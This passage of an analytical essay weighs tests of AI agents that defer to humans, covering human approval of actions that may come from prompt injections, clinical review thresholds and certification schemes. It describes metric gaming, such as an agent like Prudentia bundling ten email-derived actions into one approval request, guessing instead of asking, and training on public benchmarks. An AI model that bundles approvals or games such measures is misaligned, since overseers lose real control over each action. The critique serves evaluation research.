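The most serious objection to these tests is that the helper they assume may perform better than a real person would. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would approve the requests in successful runs and stop any action that came from an injection. In Anthropic's planted test, however, the testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

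Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge approval fatigue and treat it as a reason to prefer automatic checks. Such fatigue is a reason to use fewer prompts, but not to assume that people will judge the remaining ones correctly. TCR@0 depends least on this assumption because it counts only tasks that involve no requests.

*READY or Not* offers a better answer by calculating how accurate the clinicians would have to be for a policy to pass. Sonnet 5's policy would still pass if they got only 67.7% of the reviewed cases right, but GPT-5.6-Luna's would need 89.0%. A hospital could compare these figures with its own clinicians' results. When the researchers lowered the assumed clinician accuracy from 90% to 80% and chose new thresholds, nine of the 16 systems could reach the 76% target only by sending every case to a clinician.

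The 90% may be optimistic, since the policy tends to send clinicians the harder cases. *READY or Not* acknowledges that reviewers' success may vary with the policy, and calls for future studies to measure that success directly, along with review time.

### Other tasks and tuning to k

A test is also weak evidence about work that differs from its tasks. A hospital whose patients or records differ from those in the 750 cases would need to run the test on its own cases. *READY or Not* limits its claims to the tested kind of work and the tested version of the system, and requires a new run after a material change to either. It does not explain how a buyer would notice after deployment that the work had drifted from the kind tested.

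Developers may also tune an agent to score well on the measure. If an untrusted email lists ten jobs, an agent could ask for approval ten times, or, like Prudentia, ask the user once to endorse the whole email and then do them all. Asking once makes the task count towards TCR@1 instead of only TCR@10.

This reduces the human help needed if the user reads the email carefully. But one click now authorises ten actions, and a developer could bundle even more to raise TCR@1. Kolluri and colleagues rejected the equivalent shortcut for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate often depends on the situation. They leave the design of the request screens to future work.

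Guessing instead of asking lowers an agent's success rate only if the scoring detects the damage. In the clinical study, 21.9% of runs had a disqualifying defect in how the agent reached its answer, though some of them ended with a correct answer. When the researchers counted those 21.9% as failures, the average share of cases sent to review rose from 53.0% to 69.8%.

The full TCR@k curve makes it harder for a developer to look good by tuning to a single k, and a frozen policy prevents tuning on the final test cases. Neither helps if the developer has already trained the agent on a public benchmark. The private tests in Feng and colleagues' certificate scheme would be harder to prepare for, provided the certifying body replaced its tasks regularly and didn't let developers keep resubmitting an agent until it passed.
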